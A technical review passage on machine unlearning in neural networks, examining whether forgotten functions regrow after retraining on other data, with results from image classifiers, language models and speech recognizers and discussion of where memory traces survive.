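Plaut wanted to understand why therapy helps some patients with brain damage more than others. In one case he cites, a man with a reading disorder relearned 12 words with irregular spellings. The man also improved on 12 similar words left out of the therapy, reading one beforehand and seven afterward.

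### What may fail in deep networks

Stone and Jupp proved their results, but only for a narrow case. The network is linear, has at least as many weights as associations, stores unrelated associations, and relearns one set of them completely. Deep networks usually violate several of these conditions.

Linear models with more weights than they need are still a reasonable place to begin, because they may share important properties with deep networks and are far easier to analyze. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses such a model and proves that two linear models trained on the same datasets in opposite orders can respond very differently to the same unlearning procedure. When a network has spare weights, many settings of those weights fit the data equally well, and the order of training helps determine which one the network reaches. Its recovery after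 a reset could then depend on its training history as well as on what it has learned.

Spare weights also make the predicted recovery small. An 18-layer ResNet has roughly 11 million weights. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures with ten outputs each, which makes 500,000 associations if every output counts as one. Relearning them all would cover less than 5% of the possible directions, so the formula n₂/n would predict that less than 5% of the noise damage to another memory disappears. But real pictures have a lot in common, so they do not point in random directions, and relearning some of them may correct much more of the damage to the others.

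But the more the examples have in common, the harder it is to tell recovery from generalization, in which the network works out the omitted examples from the ones it trains on. Atkins and Murre made this objection to earlier studies in *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* (1998). Recovery depends on the network having learned the omitted examples before, whereas generalization does not. In networks with hidden units, they found recovery even without generalization, and its extent varied with how far the weights moved back toward their old values. In networks without hidden units, they did not find recovery without generalization.

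That seems to contradict Stone and Jupp, whose linear networks have no hidden units and recover without generalizing. The number of associations may explain the difference. Stone and Jupp briefly consider sets with at least as many associations as the network has weights. Relearning such a set determines every weight, so if the best weights for the two sets are close together, training on one improves the other even if the network never learned it. They note that Atkins and Murre's work points to a similar conclusion. With sets this large, measuring how much of the improvement is recovery requires a never-taught control.

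Long retraining may also reverse the effect. cybertronai's *Grapheme-sememe synthetic word reading*, an informal online reconstruction of the 1986 experiment, uses a standard network instead of a Boltzmann machine. It deletes half the weights, keeps them at zero and retrains the rest on 18 of 20 words. Over 30 runs, the share of correct output digits for the two omitted words rose only from 80.5% to 82.5% on average, and individual runs ranged from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 15. With 200 passes of retraining instead of 50, the average gain of 2 points became a loss of 5. The omitted words did not recover when the words' meanings had no features in common.

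This is weak evidence against the theory, because deleting weights damages a network differently from adding noise. Deleting half the weights at random is equivalent to halving them all and then adding an error to each, away from zero for the weights that are kept and toward zero for those that are deleted. It therefore combines damage that relearning tends to repair with damage that relearning makes worse. Since the deleted weights stayed at zero, the network also could not return to its old solution. Many methods for pruning and resetting networks do something similar, so their results need not follow the prediction for pure noise.

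Deep networks can also recover in ways the linear model leaves out. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes a case in which training on new facts first hides the old ones and then restores them. Early in training, the model's outputs shift toward the new answers, even for questions about old facts. Once the model has learned the new facts, its normalization removes this shift, and the old answers reappear without any retraining on them or repair of damaged weights. The experiments use one small, deliberately extreme model and one pretrained model, and this kind of recovery is probably weaker on real data. They also suggest that whatever helps a model generalize to new facts may prevent it from recovering the old ones.

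## Does a function return if the retraining data leave it out?

A function can return even when the retraining data leave it out, including in deep networks very different from the linear ones Stone and Jupp analyzed. The clearest evidence is the airplane experiment by Siddiqui and colleagues. They chose small image classifiers partly because the question is hard to settle in language models, where nobody can list every text that taught a fact and a model may infer the fact from others. With images, researchers know exactly which examples are in the forget set, and retraining a small network without them takes little compute.

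### The airplane experiment

The researchers trained an 18-layer ResNet on the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 for 300 passes. The forget set was 500 atypical images from the airplane class, a tenth of that class. The researchers then allowed 100 passes for a removal method to make the network forget these images. Finally, they trained the network on the retain set alone, usually for only ten passes and at a low learning rate.

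Several of the tested methods act on the network's outputs or internal signals without directly constraining its weights. SCRUB trains the network to keep its original outputs on the retain set and to move away from them on the forget set. Circuit Breakers does much the same with the network's internal signals. Random Relabeling gives each forgotten picture a new random label at every step. All three methods lowered accuracy on the forget set to near that of the never-taught control, but it then climbed back to nearly 100% during training on the retain set. The control started a little below 50% and stayed there.

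In a second version, the 500 untypical pictures came from all ten classes. The control's accuracy on them stayed very low, while accuracy after several removal methods again ended near 100%. The researchers also added some of the forgotten pictures to the retraining data and measured accuracy on the others. This helped the control slightly in the airplane version but not at all in the mixed version, where learning one untypical picture is little help in classifying another. Ordinary generalization therefore can't explain the recovery.

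The experiment needs atypical pictures, because a correct answer is evidence that something survived only if the control gets that picture wrong. A network will almost certainly classify a photograph of an ordinary airliner correctly even if it has never seen that photograph. When Siddiqui and colleagues used typical airplanes as the forget set, the control got essentially all of them right before any retraining, and they could not tell the removal methods apart. A random selection was nearly as uninformative, since most pictures in a class are typical.

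Recovery also depends on which pictures the network retrains on. The researchers took a network that had forgotten the airplanes through SCRUB and retrained it on CIFAR-10's test pictures, which it had never seen, instead of the retain set. Accuracy on the forget set still recovered, but somewhat less than with the retain set, which the network had originally learned alongside the airplanes. The linear theory also predicts more recovery from relearning old associations than from learning new ones.

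The main contrast between the control and the vulnerable methods also appeared in a 34-layer ResNet and on CIFAR-100. It was smaller on Imagenette, a ten-class set of larger photographs, where accuracy on the forget set was 85.7% after SCRUB and rose to 93.4% after retraining on the retain set. The control's accuracy fell from 67.5% to 63.5%. Siddiqui and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the smaller differences between methods below are less reliable than a jump from 50% to 100%.

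### What output tests miss

A common check on forgetting is a membership-inference attack, which uses a network's outputs to predict whether the network was trained on a given picture. A simple version was right 51.6% of the time against the SCRUB network and 52.2% against the control, compared with 50% for random guessing. SCRUB had succeeded by this measure, yet its network was one of those in which the forgotten function was easiest to restore.

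The 2023 unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, used a more demanding comparison of outputs. Each of the 1,121 teams had to make an age-guessing network forget the faces of some of the people in its training data, in about a fifth of the time that retraining from scratch would take (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024, *Are we making progress in unlearning?*).

The evaluation compares many runs of a removal method with many never-taught controls. For each forgotten picture, it looks at how confident each network is in the correct answer and searches for the rule that best separates the two groups. It then computes

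ε = the larger of ln((1 − δ − FPR) ÷ FNR) and ln((1 − δ − FNR) ÷ FPR),

where FPR and FNR are the rule's two error rates (mistaking an unlearned network for a control, or the reverse) and δ is a small fixed allowance. Ignoring δ, a rule that is wrong half the time in both directions gives ε = 0, so the groups look identical. A rule that is wrong only 10% of the time gives ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 2.2. The evaluation combines the values for all the forgotten pictures into a measure of forgetting quality, F, and the final score is

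F × (retain accuracy ÷ control's retain accuracy) × (test accuracy ÷ control's test accuracy).

The best entries beat existing methods on this score. The score involves no further training, so a function could still regrow in a model that scores well. The bilingual model that had lost its Korean also matched its English-only counterpart almost perfectly until both began training on Korean.

### Halving, zeroing and noise

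Three of the methods that Siddiqui and colleagues tested are closer to a partial reset. They damage weights throughout the network without using the forget set, then repair the network by training it on the retain set for 100 passes. One method halves every weight, another sets 20% of the weights to zero at random, and the third adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight. Noise resisted regrowth significantly better than the baseline methods, which included halving and zeroing. This difference did not show up in the membership-inference attack, which was right 53.6% of the time after halving, 54.8% after zeroing and 53.2% after noise.

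Noise of 0.02 is large for this network. A common recipe draws a unit's starting weights with a standard deviation of √(2/d), where d is the number of inputs. In the last stage of an 18-layer ResNet, most units have 512 × 9 = 4,608 inputs, which gives about 0.021, so the noise there is about as large as a new set of random weights. In the first stage, with 576 inputs per unit, the noise is about a third as large as the starting weights.

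Halving, by contrast, keeps the weights in proportion, so batch normalization can compensate for much of it. Zeroing leaves four-fifths of the weights unchanged. Noise should do the most harm to patterns stored in few weights, and Maini and colleagues found that memorized pictures depend on fewer units than ordinary ones. This could explain why noise erased most of what was special about the forget set while lowering general accuracy by only a few points, though Siddiqui and colleagues did not test this.

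They did vary the length of the repair stage, and compared noise with plain training on the retain set under weight decay, a method they call Catastrophic Forgetting. The arrows show accuracy on the forget set before and after the final round of training on the retain set:

| Passes during removal | Weight decay: forget set | Weight decay: final test accuracy | Noise: forget set | Noise: final test accuracy |
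|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% → 100.0% | 93.7% | 43.5% → 61.1% | 90.1% |
| 10 | 94.5% → 99.3% | 93.4% | 52.8% → 61.4% | 89.9% |
| 30 | 77.8% → 93.6% | 93.2% | 53.3% → 60.7% | 89.6% |
| 100 | 41.8% → 66.1% | 92.8% | 45.8% → 58.6% | 89.6% |

After 100 passes, weight decay seemed to have removed slightly more of the function than noise had, but 24 points came back, compared with 13 after noise. Noise prevented regrowth about as well after one pass as after 100, so the damage itself caused most of the resistance. Noise also lowered accuracy on new pictures by three to four points. Across all the methods, those that best prevented regrowth had the lowest test accuracy.

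Even after noise, the network ended roughly ten points above the control. Some of that gap may be real memory, but the final round of training also raised the noisy network's test accuracy, from 86.0% to 89.6% in the 100-pass case, so that round was still repairing general damage. Part of the 13-point gain on the forget set could come from the same repair. Separating the two would require a control with the same noise and the same repair, but Siddiqui and colleagues gave theirs only the final round.

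### Distance and connectivity

Siddiqui and colleagues first tried to predict regrowth from the straight-line distance between the network's weights before and after removal. Random Relabeling, SCRUB and Circuit Breakers had moved the weights only a little. Weight decay had moved them further, and noise was one of the two methods that moved them furthest. Networks whose weights had moved further generally resisted regrowth better.

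Before any repair, halving the weights moves them by half the norm of the weight vector, and zeroing a random fifth moves them by about √0.2 ≈ 0.45 of the norm. The network has about 11 million weights, so adding noise moves them by about 0.02 × √11,000,000 ≈ 66, regardless of the norm.

The other candidate was linear mode connectivity, which asks whether a network keeps working along the straight line between two sets of weights. For a mixing value m between 0 and 1, the researchers built the network

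θ(m) = (1 − m) × original weights + m × weights after removal

and measured its accuracy, mixing the batch-normalization averages in the same way. Between the original and the SCRUB network, accuracy held up all along the line. Between the original and the never-taught control, it collapsed partway, although both had started from the same random weights. Weight decay also produced such a barrier.

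The distance the weights moved predicted resistance to regrowth better than the size of the barrier did, mainly because of one method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, which is designed to create a barrier. It trains the network to do well on the retain set while making the halfway point between it and the original do badly. It produced a larger barrier than other methods but moved the weights relatively little. On CIFAR-10 it resisted regrowth less well than noise did, though it held up much better on CIFAR-100. The researchers suspect that it fell short because it works through the network's outputs and changes the weights only indirectly. The barrier also lies on the straight line back to the original function, and training can follow another route.

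They also tried increasing the distance directly, by rewarding the network for moving away from its original weights while it trained on the retain set. On CIFAR-10, this was as promising as noise. As a second stage, it also made the SCRUB and Circuit Breakers networks much harder to revive, whereas TAR, a method designed to make language models resist relearning, added no resistance. But with the same settings, the distance method failed in the 34-layer network. On Imagenette, it ended at 73.9% on the forget set, compared with 78.9% for noise and 63.5% for the control.

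How far the weights move can't be the whole explanation, because rescaling a ReLU network can move its weights a long way without changing what it does. A method designed only to maximize distance could therefore remove nothing. But the evidence compares about a dozen methods, most of which were not designed to maximize distance, and among these a long move probably does mean that much has changed.

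### Why noise seems to have opposite effects

The result for noise looks like the reverse of Stone and Jupp's, in which noise favors recovery while uniform shrinking favors further loss. The disagreement comes partly from when the measurements begin. Stone and Jupp compare the network just after the damage with the same network after retraining. Siddiqui and colleagues first measure the noisy network after it has trained on the retain set, so some of the recovery that the linear theory describes could already have happened.

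In their results, the noisy network got 43.5% of the forgotten pictures right after one pass of repair, about 53% after 10 or 30 passes, and 45.8% after 100. Each figure is based on about 400 pictures and has a sampling error of roughly 2.5 points, so the early rise is probably more than chance. The later fall resembles the result of the informal word-reading experiment, in which longer retraining turned a small recovery into a loss.

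The theory also predicts that retraining a network of this size will undo less than 5% of the noise damage. The two results are consistent if noise "favors recovery" in the sense that retraining then repairs the old memory instead of damaging it further, even if it restores little of it.

The recovery after SCRUB is much harder to explain with the linear model. A linear network that already gets every retained example right has no error left to correct, so training on the retain set would not move its weights. A deep classifier always has some error left, since its probabilities never reach 100%, and the forgotten pictures share features with the retained ones. SCRUB also has to push down accuracy on the forget set throughout the removal stage, and it stops doing so when retraining begins. If weights that suit both sets are still close by, the network may return to them. Siddiqui and colleagues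 did not establish this mechanism, but it would explain why moving the weights far away helps.

Barriers don't occur in the linear theory either, because if two sets of weights both give a linear network the right outputs on the retain set, every weighted average of them does too.

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) combines shrinking and noise by repeatedly blending the current weights with random ones. If each round scales the current weights by 0.9, the contribution of the original weights falls to about 12% after 20 rounds, and with enough rounds the network becomes a new random one.

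### Resetting the last layers

In *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022) proposed two methods that retrain the last k layers of a network and freeze the rest. EU-k (exact unlearning) resets those layers and trains them from scratch on the retain set. CF-k (catastrophic forgetting) keeps their trained weights and continues training them on the retain set. Goel and colleagues intended the two methods as simple baselines and as a way to find out how deep in a network the information to be unlearned lies.

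EU-k is a good test of whether retraining on other data can restore a function, because the new layers are never trained on the forgotten pictures. If the finished network recognizes those pictures better than a control network that was never trained on them, the information must have come through the frozen layers.

Hoang, Rana and colleagues (2023), in *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network. They retrained its last three layers without 500 chosen airplane pictures. The control network got 9.28% of those pictures wrong, or about 46, while the network with the retrained layers (EU-k) got 0.12% wrong, which is less than one picture on average. Most of the 500 were easy, so only the 46 or so that the control missed could reveal memory, and the EU-k network classified nearly all of them correctly.

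A larger test had a similar result. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) tried to make an 18-layer ResNet forget 2,000 airplane pictures, half of that class's training set. For EU-k, they reset the output layer and the last two residual blocks, which hold about three-quarters of the network's weights, and retrained them for ten passes. The EU-k network's error on the forgotten airplanes was 1.12%, compared with 9.47% for the control, which had never seen them. By that measure, about 88% of the advantage from having seen the pictures remained after the reset and retraining. CF-k's error was 0.00%, so it removed nothing measurable.

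Both EU-k networks had nearly the same accuracy on new pictures as their controls, so too little retraining does not explain why the resets failed. Adding noise to the whole network, as Siddiqui and colleagues did, was far more effective. One difference is that the noise also reached the early layers, which EU-k leaves untouched, but the experiments also used different forget sets and measures of memory.

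Goel and colleagues designed a harder test than deleting ordinary pictures. They took 2,000 cats and 2,000 dogs from CIFAR-10, swapped their labels, and trained a 110-layer ResNet on the whole dataset. The task was then to forget the 4,000 mislabeled pictures. They did the same with 400 pictures of maples and oaks from CIFAR-100. The table shows how many of those pictures each network still assigned to the wrong one of the two classes:

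| Network | Cats and dogs, out of 4,000 | Maples and oaks, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,016 | 395 |
| Last 10 layers trained further (CF-10) | 1,226 | 325 |
| Last 50 layers trained further (CF-50) | 569 | 86 |
| Never-taught control | 390 | 64 |

The control also makes mistakes, because the classes look alike. Further training of the last 50 layers removed 93% of the confusion beyond the control's level on both datasets. Training only the last ten layers removed 68% of it for cats and dogs but 21% for maples and oaks.

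Discarding the trained weights (EU-k) removed only slightly more of the confusion in this test than training them further (CF-k), and it took about twice as long. Most of the remaining confusion came from the frozen layers. Goel and colleagues could still detect the swapped labels after retraining almost 30% of the layers from scratch. After retraining half the network, they couldn't tell whether the confusion was gone or the test had become too weak to detect it.

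Training the original network with early stopping and CutMix, an augmentation method that pastes parts of pictures together, also made the confusion easier to remove later. Resetting ten layers of that network worked almost as well as resetting 50 layers of a network trained without them.

The methods can also save less time than expected. In the experiment by Hoang and colleagues, EU-k took 821 seconds and full retraining took 1,021, so EU-k would have been far too slow for the NeurIPS competition. Hsu and colleagues used a much shorter version, with ten passes compared with 137 for their control.

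### Forgetting pictures and forgetting classes

EU-k seems to work much better when the forget set is an entire class. Goel and colleagues removed one class from a small five-class version of CIFAR-10. The original network assigned 98.0% of that class's training pictures to it. After they retrained only the output layer from scratch, the figure was 9.6%, and after ten layers it was 2.0%. The control, naturally, assigned none. Hsu and colleagues got an even sharper contrast with the full CIFAR-10:

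| Error on the forget set | Half the airplanes removed | All the airplanes removed |
|---|---|---|
| Never-taught control | 9.47% | 100% |
| EU-k | 1.12% | 100% |
| CF-k | 0.00% | 0.06% |

Hsu and colleagues compare removing a class to transfer learning, in which engineers retrain the last layers of a trained network for a new task. Here the new task has nine classes instead of ten. The retraining data contain no pictures labeled "airplane", so the retrained layers never learn to give that answer. If half the airplane pictures stay in the data, the retrained layers learn from them which signals mean "airplane". The frozen layers turn the removed pictures into much the same signals, so the network recognizes those airplanes again.

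The perfect score on whole classes is therefore largely due to the missing label. The frozen layers may still hold what they learned about airplanes, but nothing in the retraining data requires the network to use it.

CF-k fails for a related reason. Further training mainly changes predictions that the data contradict. In the swapped-label test, the retain set was full of correctly labeled cats and dogs, which contradicted the wrong labels. When all the airplanes are removed, no remaining picture contradicts the network's airplane predictions, and if it already classifies the other nine classes perfectly, training has little error to correct. Goel and colleagues did get substantial forgetting from CF-k in their class test, where the share of pictures still assigned to the removed class fell to 15.6% with ten layers. But they used a different network, a much smaller dataset and a different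 training schedule, any of which could explain the difference.

Hsu and colleagues also measured how long each network took to relearn the forgotten pictures when trained on them directly. For the whole airplane class, the control needed an average of 12.67 passes to return close to the original network's error. The EU-k network needed 2.67, a savings score of 0.79 relative to the control, although both networks began with 100% error. Some of this advantage may come from plasticity rather than memory, because the EU-k network's last layers had been reset and then trained for only ten passes, while the control had trained for 137. Resetting and retraining the control's last layers in the same way would make the comparison fair.

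The five-class version gave the opposite result. The control relearned the missing class in one pass, while the EU-k network had not relearned it after 30. But Hsu and colleagues had first trained the control on all of CIFAR-10, including the missing class, even though the control was meant to have had no training on that class.

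## Where in the network do the traces survive?

Hsu and colleagues reset the last layers of a network, which then relearned the airplane class in about a fifth of the time the control took. Any memory that sped up relearning must have been in the layers they didn't reset. But the result doesn't show whether retraining restores the function in the same units as before or builds it from different ones.

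### Compensation without training

Some apparent regrowth happens before any training. Researchers often study part of a network by ablating it, which means blocking its output or replacing it with output from an unrelated text, while leaving the other weights unchanged. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one layer at a time in a seven-billion-weight language model, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more to the model's preferred next word. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower that word's score, lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes made up for about 70% of the loss.

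The model cannot have learned anything here, because no weights changed in response. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation after ablating single attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly between texts. Perhaps 30% of it came from the final normalization step, which divides the signal by its size. Ablating a head tends to make the signal smaller, so this step divides by a smaller number, which makes every remaining contribution larger.

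Rushing and Nanda thought a single explanation unlikely. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is one. They studied language models judging whether statements were true, and found one or two core units responsible for about half of the verdict. They then varied the strength λ of the core signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed). For 68 of 81 later components, the contribution to the verdict followed a straight line:

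contribution = own part + γ × λ

γ was negative in 52 of these, meaning the component already worked against the core signal in the intact model. Suppose the core unit adds 4 points to the correct answer's score and a later component subtracts 1 point in response. Ablating the core unit removes both effects, so the score falls by 3 instead of 4. The drop is smaller because the later component stops subtracting, not because it takes over any of the core unit's work. Ahmad and colleagues tested one kind of judgment in most of their models and chose components linked to words for true and false, so other compensation may work differently.

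A score measured right after a reset therefore already includes compensation. Only a further rise during training is regrowth.

### Old place or new place

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, looked for where a function regrew in three small language models: DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2. They trained the models to mark names in news text, then tried to remove the concept of place names. They compared each neuron's average activity on place names with its average on other words, ranked the neurons by the difference, and scaled the ranks from 0 to 1 to get a score they call concept saliency. They then set the weights of the most salient half of the neurons to zero and retrained the model on the original task. This was pruning rather than a reset, and the retraining data were full of place names.

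DistilBERT's F1 score, which counts both missed names and false finds against the model, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. It was back to 0.915 after two passes through the data and 0.928 after eight. The table shows how DistilBERT's salient neurons (those scoring above 0.5) were distributed over its layers, adjusted for the number of neurons left in each:

| Layer | Before pruning | After pruning and retraining |
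|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 12.3% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 11.4% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 3 | 11.4% | 16.3% |
| 4 | 13.5% | 20.1% |
| 5 | 19.0% | 16.0% |
| 6 | 22.1% | 9.0% |

Lo and colleagues conclude that the concept moved from later layers to earlier ones, but it seems more accurate to say that it spread toward the middle of the network. Some of the shift follows from the method. Saliency is only a neuron's rank within the network, and pruning had removed the highest-ranked neurons, many of them in the last layers, so the remaining neurons rose in rank whether or not they learned anything. When the researchers pruned neurons for people's names instead, the last layer still had the highest average saliency after retraining (0.872, compared with 0.759 in layer 3).

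The evidence from DistilGPT2 is weaker. Pruning the half most salient for place names lowered its F1 score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while pruning a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. If the model had kept this ability in the salient half, pruning that half should have caused the larger drop. The last layer's share of salient neurons fell from 25.8% to 7.8% after targeted pruning and retraining, but in the DistilGPT2 model used for the random-pruning test, that share was 7.0% before any pruning. The two models' shares therefore differed before pruning by as much as the change attributed to relocation.

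Lo and colleagues also compared the words that each neuron responded to most strongly before and after. In DistilBERT, neurons that came to respond to place names had often responded to related words originally. One neuron in layer 5 originally responded to words including "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two passes of retraining, the words it responded to most strongly included "Maltese", "Egyptian" and "Damascus", and after eight passes "Bronze" had returned as well. Such a neuron may need only a small change to respond to place names, which would help explain the fast recovery, but the researchers caution that the exact relationship is unclear. In DistilGPT2, most neurons kept similar meanings whether or not they had become salient for place names.

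A function can also return to the components that originally performed it. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes damage caused by training on corrupted data. After three passes through clean data, an attention head that had stopped being important to the task was important again, and its attention pattern resembled the original one. The feed-forward layers had also returned to their original mechanisms. The original components were still available, whereas Lo and colleagues had pruned theirs.

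Miao and Dobs (2025), in *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, compared temporary and permanent removal of filters in the same VGG network, which was trained to recognize both faces and objects. For each task, they identified the 20% of filters in the last convolutional layer whose removal most reduced performance. Removing the face filters lowered face accuracy from 92.54% to 30.45%. In some runs they disabled the filters only at the start of retraining, which let them recover, and in others they kept them disabled throughout.

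Whether Miao and Dobs removed the filters temporarily or permanently, accuracy returned to its old level or higher as long as the retraining data included the task. After temporary removal, the object filters became about as important for recognizing objects as before. The face filters regained more of their importance when the network retrained on both tasks than when it retrained on faces alone. After permanent removal, another part of the network must have taken over, but Miao and Dobs did not identify it. They disabled filters in only one layer, so the earlier layers could still supply most of what the network needed to recognize a face.

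Simple arithmetic suggests why a function might return to its old place when it can. Suppose a unit multiplies its input x by an incoming weight w, and the next layer multiplies the result by an outgoing weight v. The unit contributes v × w × x to the output. One gradient step on w changes this contribution by an amount proportional to

v² × x².

If damage has erased the incoming weight w in two units, but one still has an outgoing weight of 1 and the other only 0.1, the same step restores the first unit's contribution 100 times as fast. The surviving outgoing weights therefore give an advantage to the unit that had the role before. None of these studies tested this simplified argument, but it matters for the design of resets. The usual unit reset removes the advantage because it also sets outgoing weights to zero, whereas re-randomizing a whole layer preserves it because the next layer's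 weights stay in place.

### A lost language

Plantinga and colleagues trained speech recognizers on German and then French. Each had a 12-layer encoder, which processes the sound, and a decoder, which writes the text. After 4,000 updates on French, the researchers connected the encoder to its old German decoder. The decoder predicted 25.9% of the pieces of German words correctly, about the same as the 25.4% it achieved when given shuffled input instead of speech, so it was apparently guessing from the preceding text alone. The German-first networks eventually did as well in French as networks trained only on French (93.6% and 93.7%).

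To look for remaining traces of German, the researchers froze the networks and trained a simple classifier on each encoder layer to identify German phonemes, the speech sounds that distinguish words. Accuracy was highest in layers 5 to 8, but the advantage of the German-first networks over the French-only ones was largest in layers 1 to 4 and had disappeared by the last four layers. Networks trained on English before French had part of this advantage, probably because English and German sounds are related.

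A second measure compared which of 500 German recordings each network represented as similar. It again showed a trace of German in layers 1 to 4 and almost none in higher layers. On average, the trace was strongest after roughly 5,000 to 6,700 updates of German training and weakened slightly with more.

Neither measure shows that these early layers made relearning faster, so Plantinga and colleagues tested this by exchanging groups of layers between German-first and French-only networks. They first trained the hybrids on French for 2,000 updates, with almost all the weights frozen, so that the parts could adjust to each other. Then they trained them on German. Exchanging layers 1 to 4 reduced the German-first networks' lead the most, and the researchers say the lead disappeared.

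This does not mean that the early layers provided all of it. In an exchange, the French-only network receives the German-trained layers that the other network loses. Suppose the early layers contribute E to the lead, the rest of the network contributes R, and the two simply add up:

lead before the exchange = E + R
lead after the exchange = R − E

If the early layers were responsible for the whole lead of 14.3%, the exchange should have reversed it, putting the formerly French-only network 14.3% ahead. A lead of zero would mean that E and R were equal, and so that the early layers accounted for about half of the original lead. Half is a more cautious estimate than all, though the contributions may not simply add, and fitting the parts together may have weakened the traces.

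Plantinga and colleagues suggest that early layers resist change because altering a low-level sound feature disturbs every layer above it, while changing a late layer disrupts less. If so, training on something else will mainly overwrite the late layers. These networks were trained further, not reset, so the result shows which traces survive further training. Resetting the last layers would leave those early traces in place.

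### Traces of single facts

Early sound features can serve a whole language, but a trace can also be specific to one fact. In Zhou's study, a language model relearned partly forgotten facts faster than it learned new ones, even after accounting for the old facts' head start.

When Zhou compared facts at equal starting levels, the relearning advantage on the log-odds scale rose from 0.16–0.21 to 0.22–0.26 across the three runs. If the head start had caused the faster relearning, adjusting for it should have reduced the advantage. Zhou also fitted a straight line relating each fact's relearning advantage to its remaining head start. The line's value at a head start of zero estimates the advantage without any leftover behavior, and it was positive in every fit. That estimate may rely on extrapolation, because a head start of zero can lie outside the range where both histories have data.

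The gap in the probability of the correct answer peaked after about two relearning updates and had nearly disappeared by the 16th. The relearning advantage was about as large after 250 steps of training on new facts as after 100, even though the head start was roughly three times as large after 250. How well the model still answered was therefore a poor predictor of how much easier the fact was to relearn.

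Zhou does not say where in the weights a fact's trace lies, and internal measurements have not located it either. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored how accessible removed knowledge remained inside language models. Models with higher scores needed fewer training steps to recover the knowledge (a correlation of −0.70), but the scores did not predict which facts would return.

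### Reading the weights directly

In very small networks, researchers can inspect the weights themselves. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained two-layer networks on Boolean formulas such as

(A and B and C and D) or (E and F and G and H).

The network must output yes whenever all the variables in at least one group, or clause, are true. Some first-layer units develop large positive weights for the variables in a clause, so the clause is visible in the weights. Other units suppress false positives.

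The researchers removed one clause in three ways. Gradient ascent trains the network to do worse on that clause. The task-vector method trains a copy further on the clause and subtracts the resulting weight changes from the original. In distillation, a new network starts with random weights and learns from the original's outputs on data without the clause. The table shows the median number of passes before the network again recognized 80% of the cases that satisfy the removed clause, within a limit of 60. It also shows the distance between the directions of the clause's weights before and after removal, which is 0 for the same direction and about 1 for unrelated directions.

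| Removal method | Distance | Retrained on the removed clause | Retrained on all clauses | Retrained on other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000–0.002 | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% never recovered) |
| Task vector | 0.004–0.017 | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% never recovered) |
| Distillation | 0.99–1.01 | 17 | Never | Never |

Gradient ascent and the task vector made the network fail on the clause but left its pattern of weights almost intact. Training on other clauses could then restore the removed one, even when they shared no variables with it. The distilled network had started from random weights, and training on the other clauses never restored the removed one. Oddly, it also failed to learn the clause from the full dataset, which contained it. Kodama and colleagues suggest that its new structure could not easily accommodate another clause. But they retrained it at a fiftieth of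 the learning rate used for distillation, so its resistance to regrowth may come partly from slow learning in general.

Kodama and colleagues then asked whether recovery retraced the removal. They took the change in a clause's weights during retraining and calculated how much of it lay along the line of the earlier removal:

parallel fraction = length of the part along that line ÷ length of the whole change

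After training on other clauses, the averages for the removed clause were between 0.98 and 1.00. With four weights per clause, a random change would average about 0.42, so random drift can't explain the result.

A high parallel fraction is weaker evidence that the network was restoring a memory than the return of the correct answers. The variables in a clause are interchangeable, so training tends to move all their weights together. If removal lowers four weights from 1 to 0.8 and later training raises them all to 0.9, the parallel fraction is 1. It would also be 1 if training lowered them all further by the same amount, because the measure doesn't distinguish increases from decreases. After task-vector removal, the parallel fraction was close to 1 even for clauses the researchers had not tried to remove.

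### Choosing what to reset

Of the experiments on where traces survive, one by Maini and colleagues comes closest to testing an actual layer reset. They reset one layer of a network that had memorized wrong labels, then retrained that layer on correctly labeled pictures while keeping all the other layers frozen. The wrong labels returned, so the information about them had to be in the frozen layers. When the memorized examples were instead atypical pictures with correct labels, the memorized answers came back whichever layer they reset.

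This is a useful check before resetting a layer to remove a function. If the function returns, the other layers contain enough to restore it, but they may also contain enough when it doesn't return, because training may have found a different solution. In one MNIST network, accuracy on the mislabeled pictures rose above 70% while the fifth layer was retraining, then ended below 10%, so stopping earlier would have led to the opposite conclusion about that layer.

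Resetting only the critical layers, those whose reset does the most damage, is also unreliable because it can miss backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, on a task with three known main heads and eight known backups. The backups hardly stood out when heads were ranked by the effect of ablating each one alone in the intact model. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ranking heads by how much their importance grew after the main heads were removed raised this to 94%. Someone planning a reset should therefore remove the obvious components first and then measure the others again.

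Which layers to reset also depends on the function. For a lost language, resetting only the last layers would leave the early sound features that speed up relearning. For place names in DistilBERT, the middle layers could take over after pruning, so resetting only the last layers would probably not prevent regrowth if the training data still contained place names. Exchanging layers with a network that was never taught the function, as Plantinga and colleagues did, is a more direct way to find which layers speed up relearning, but it requires training a second network.

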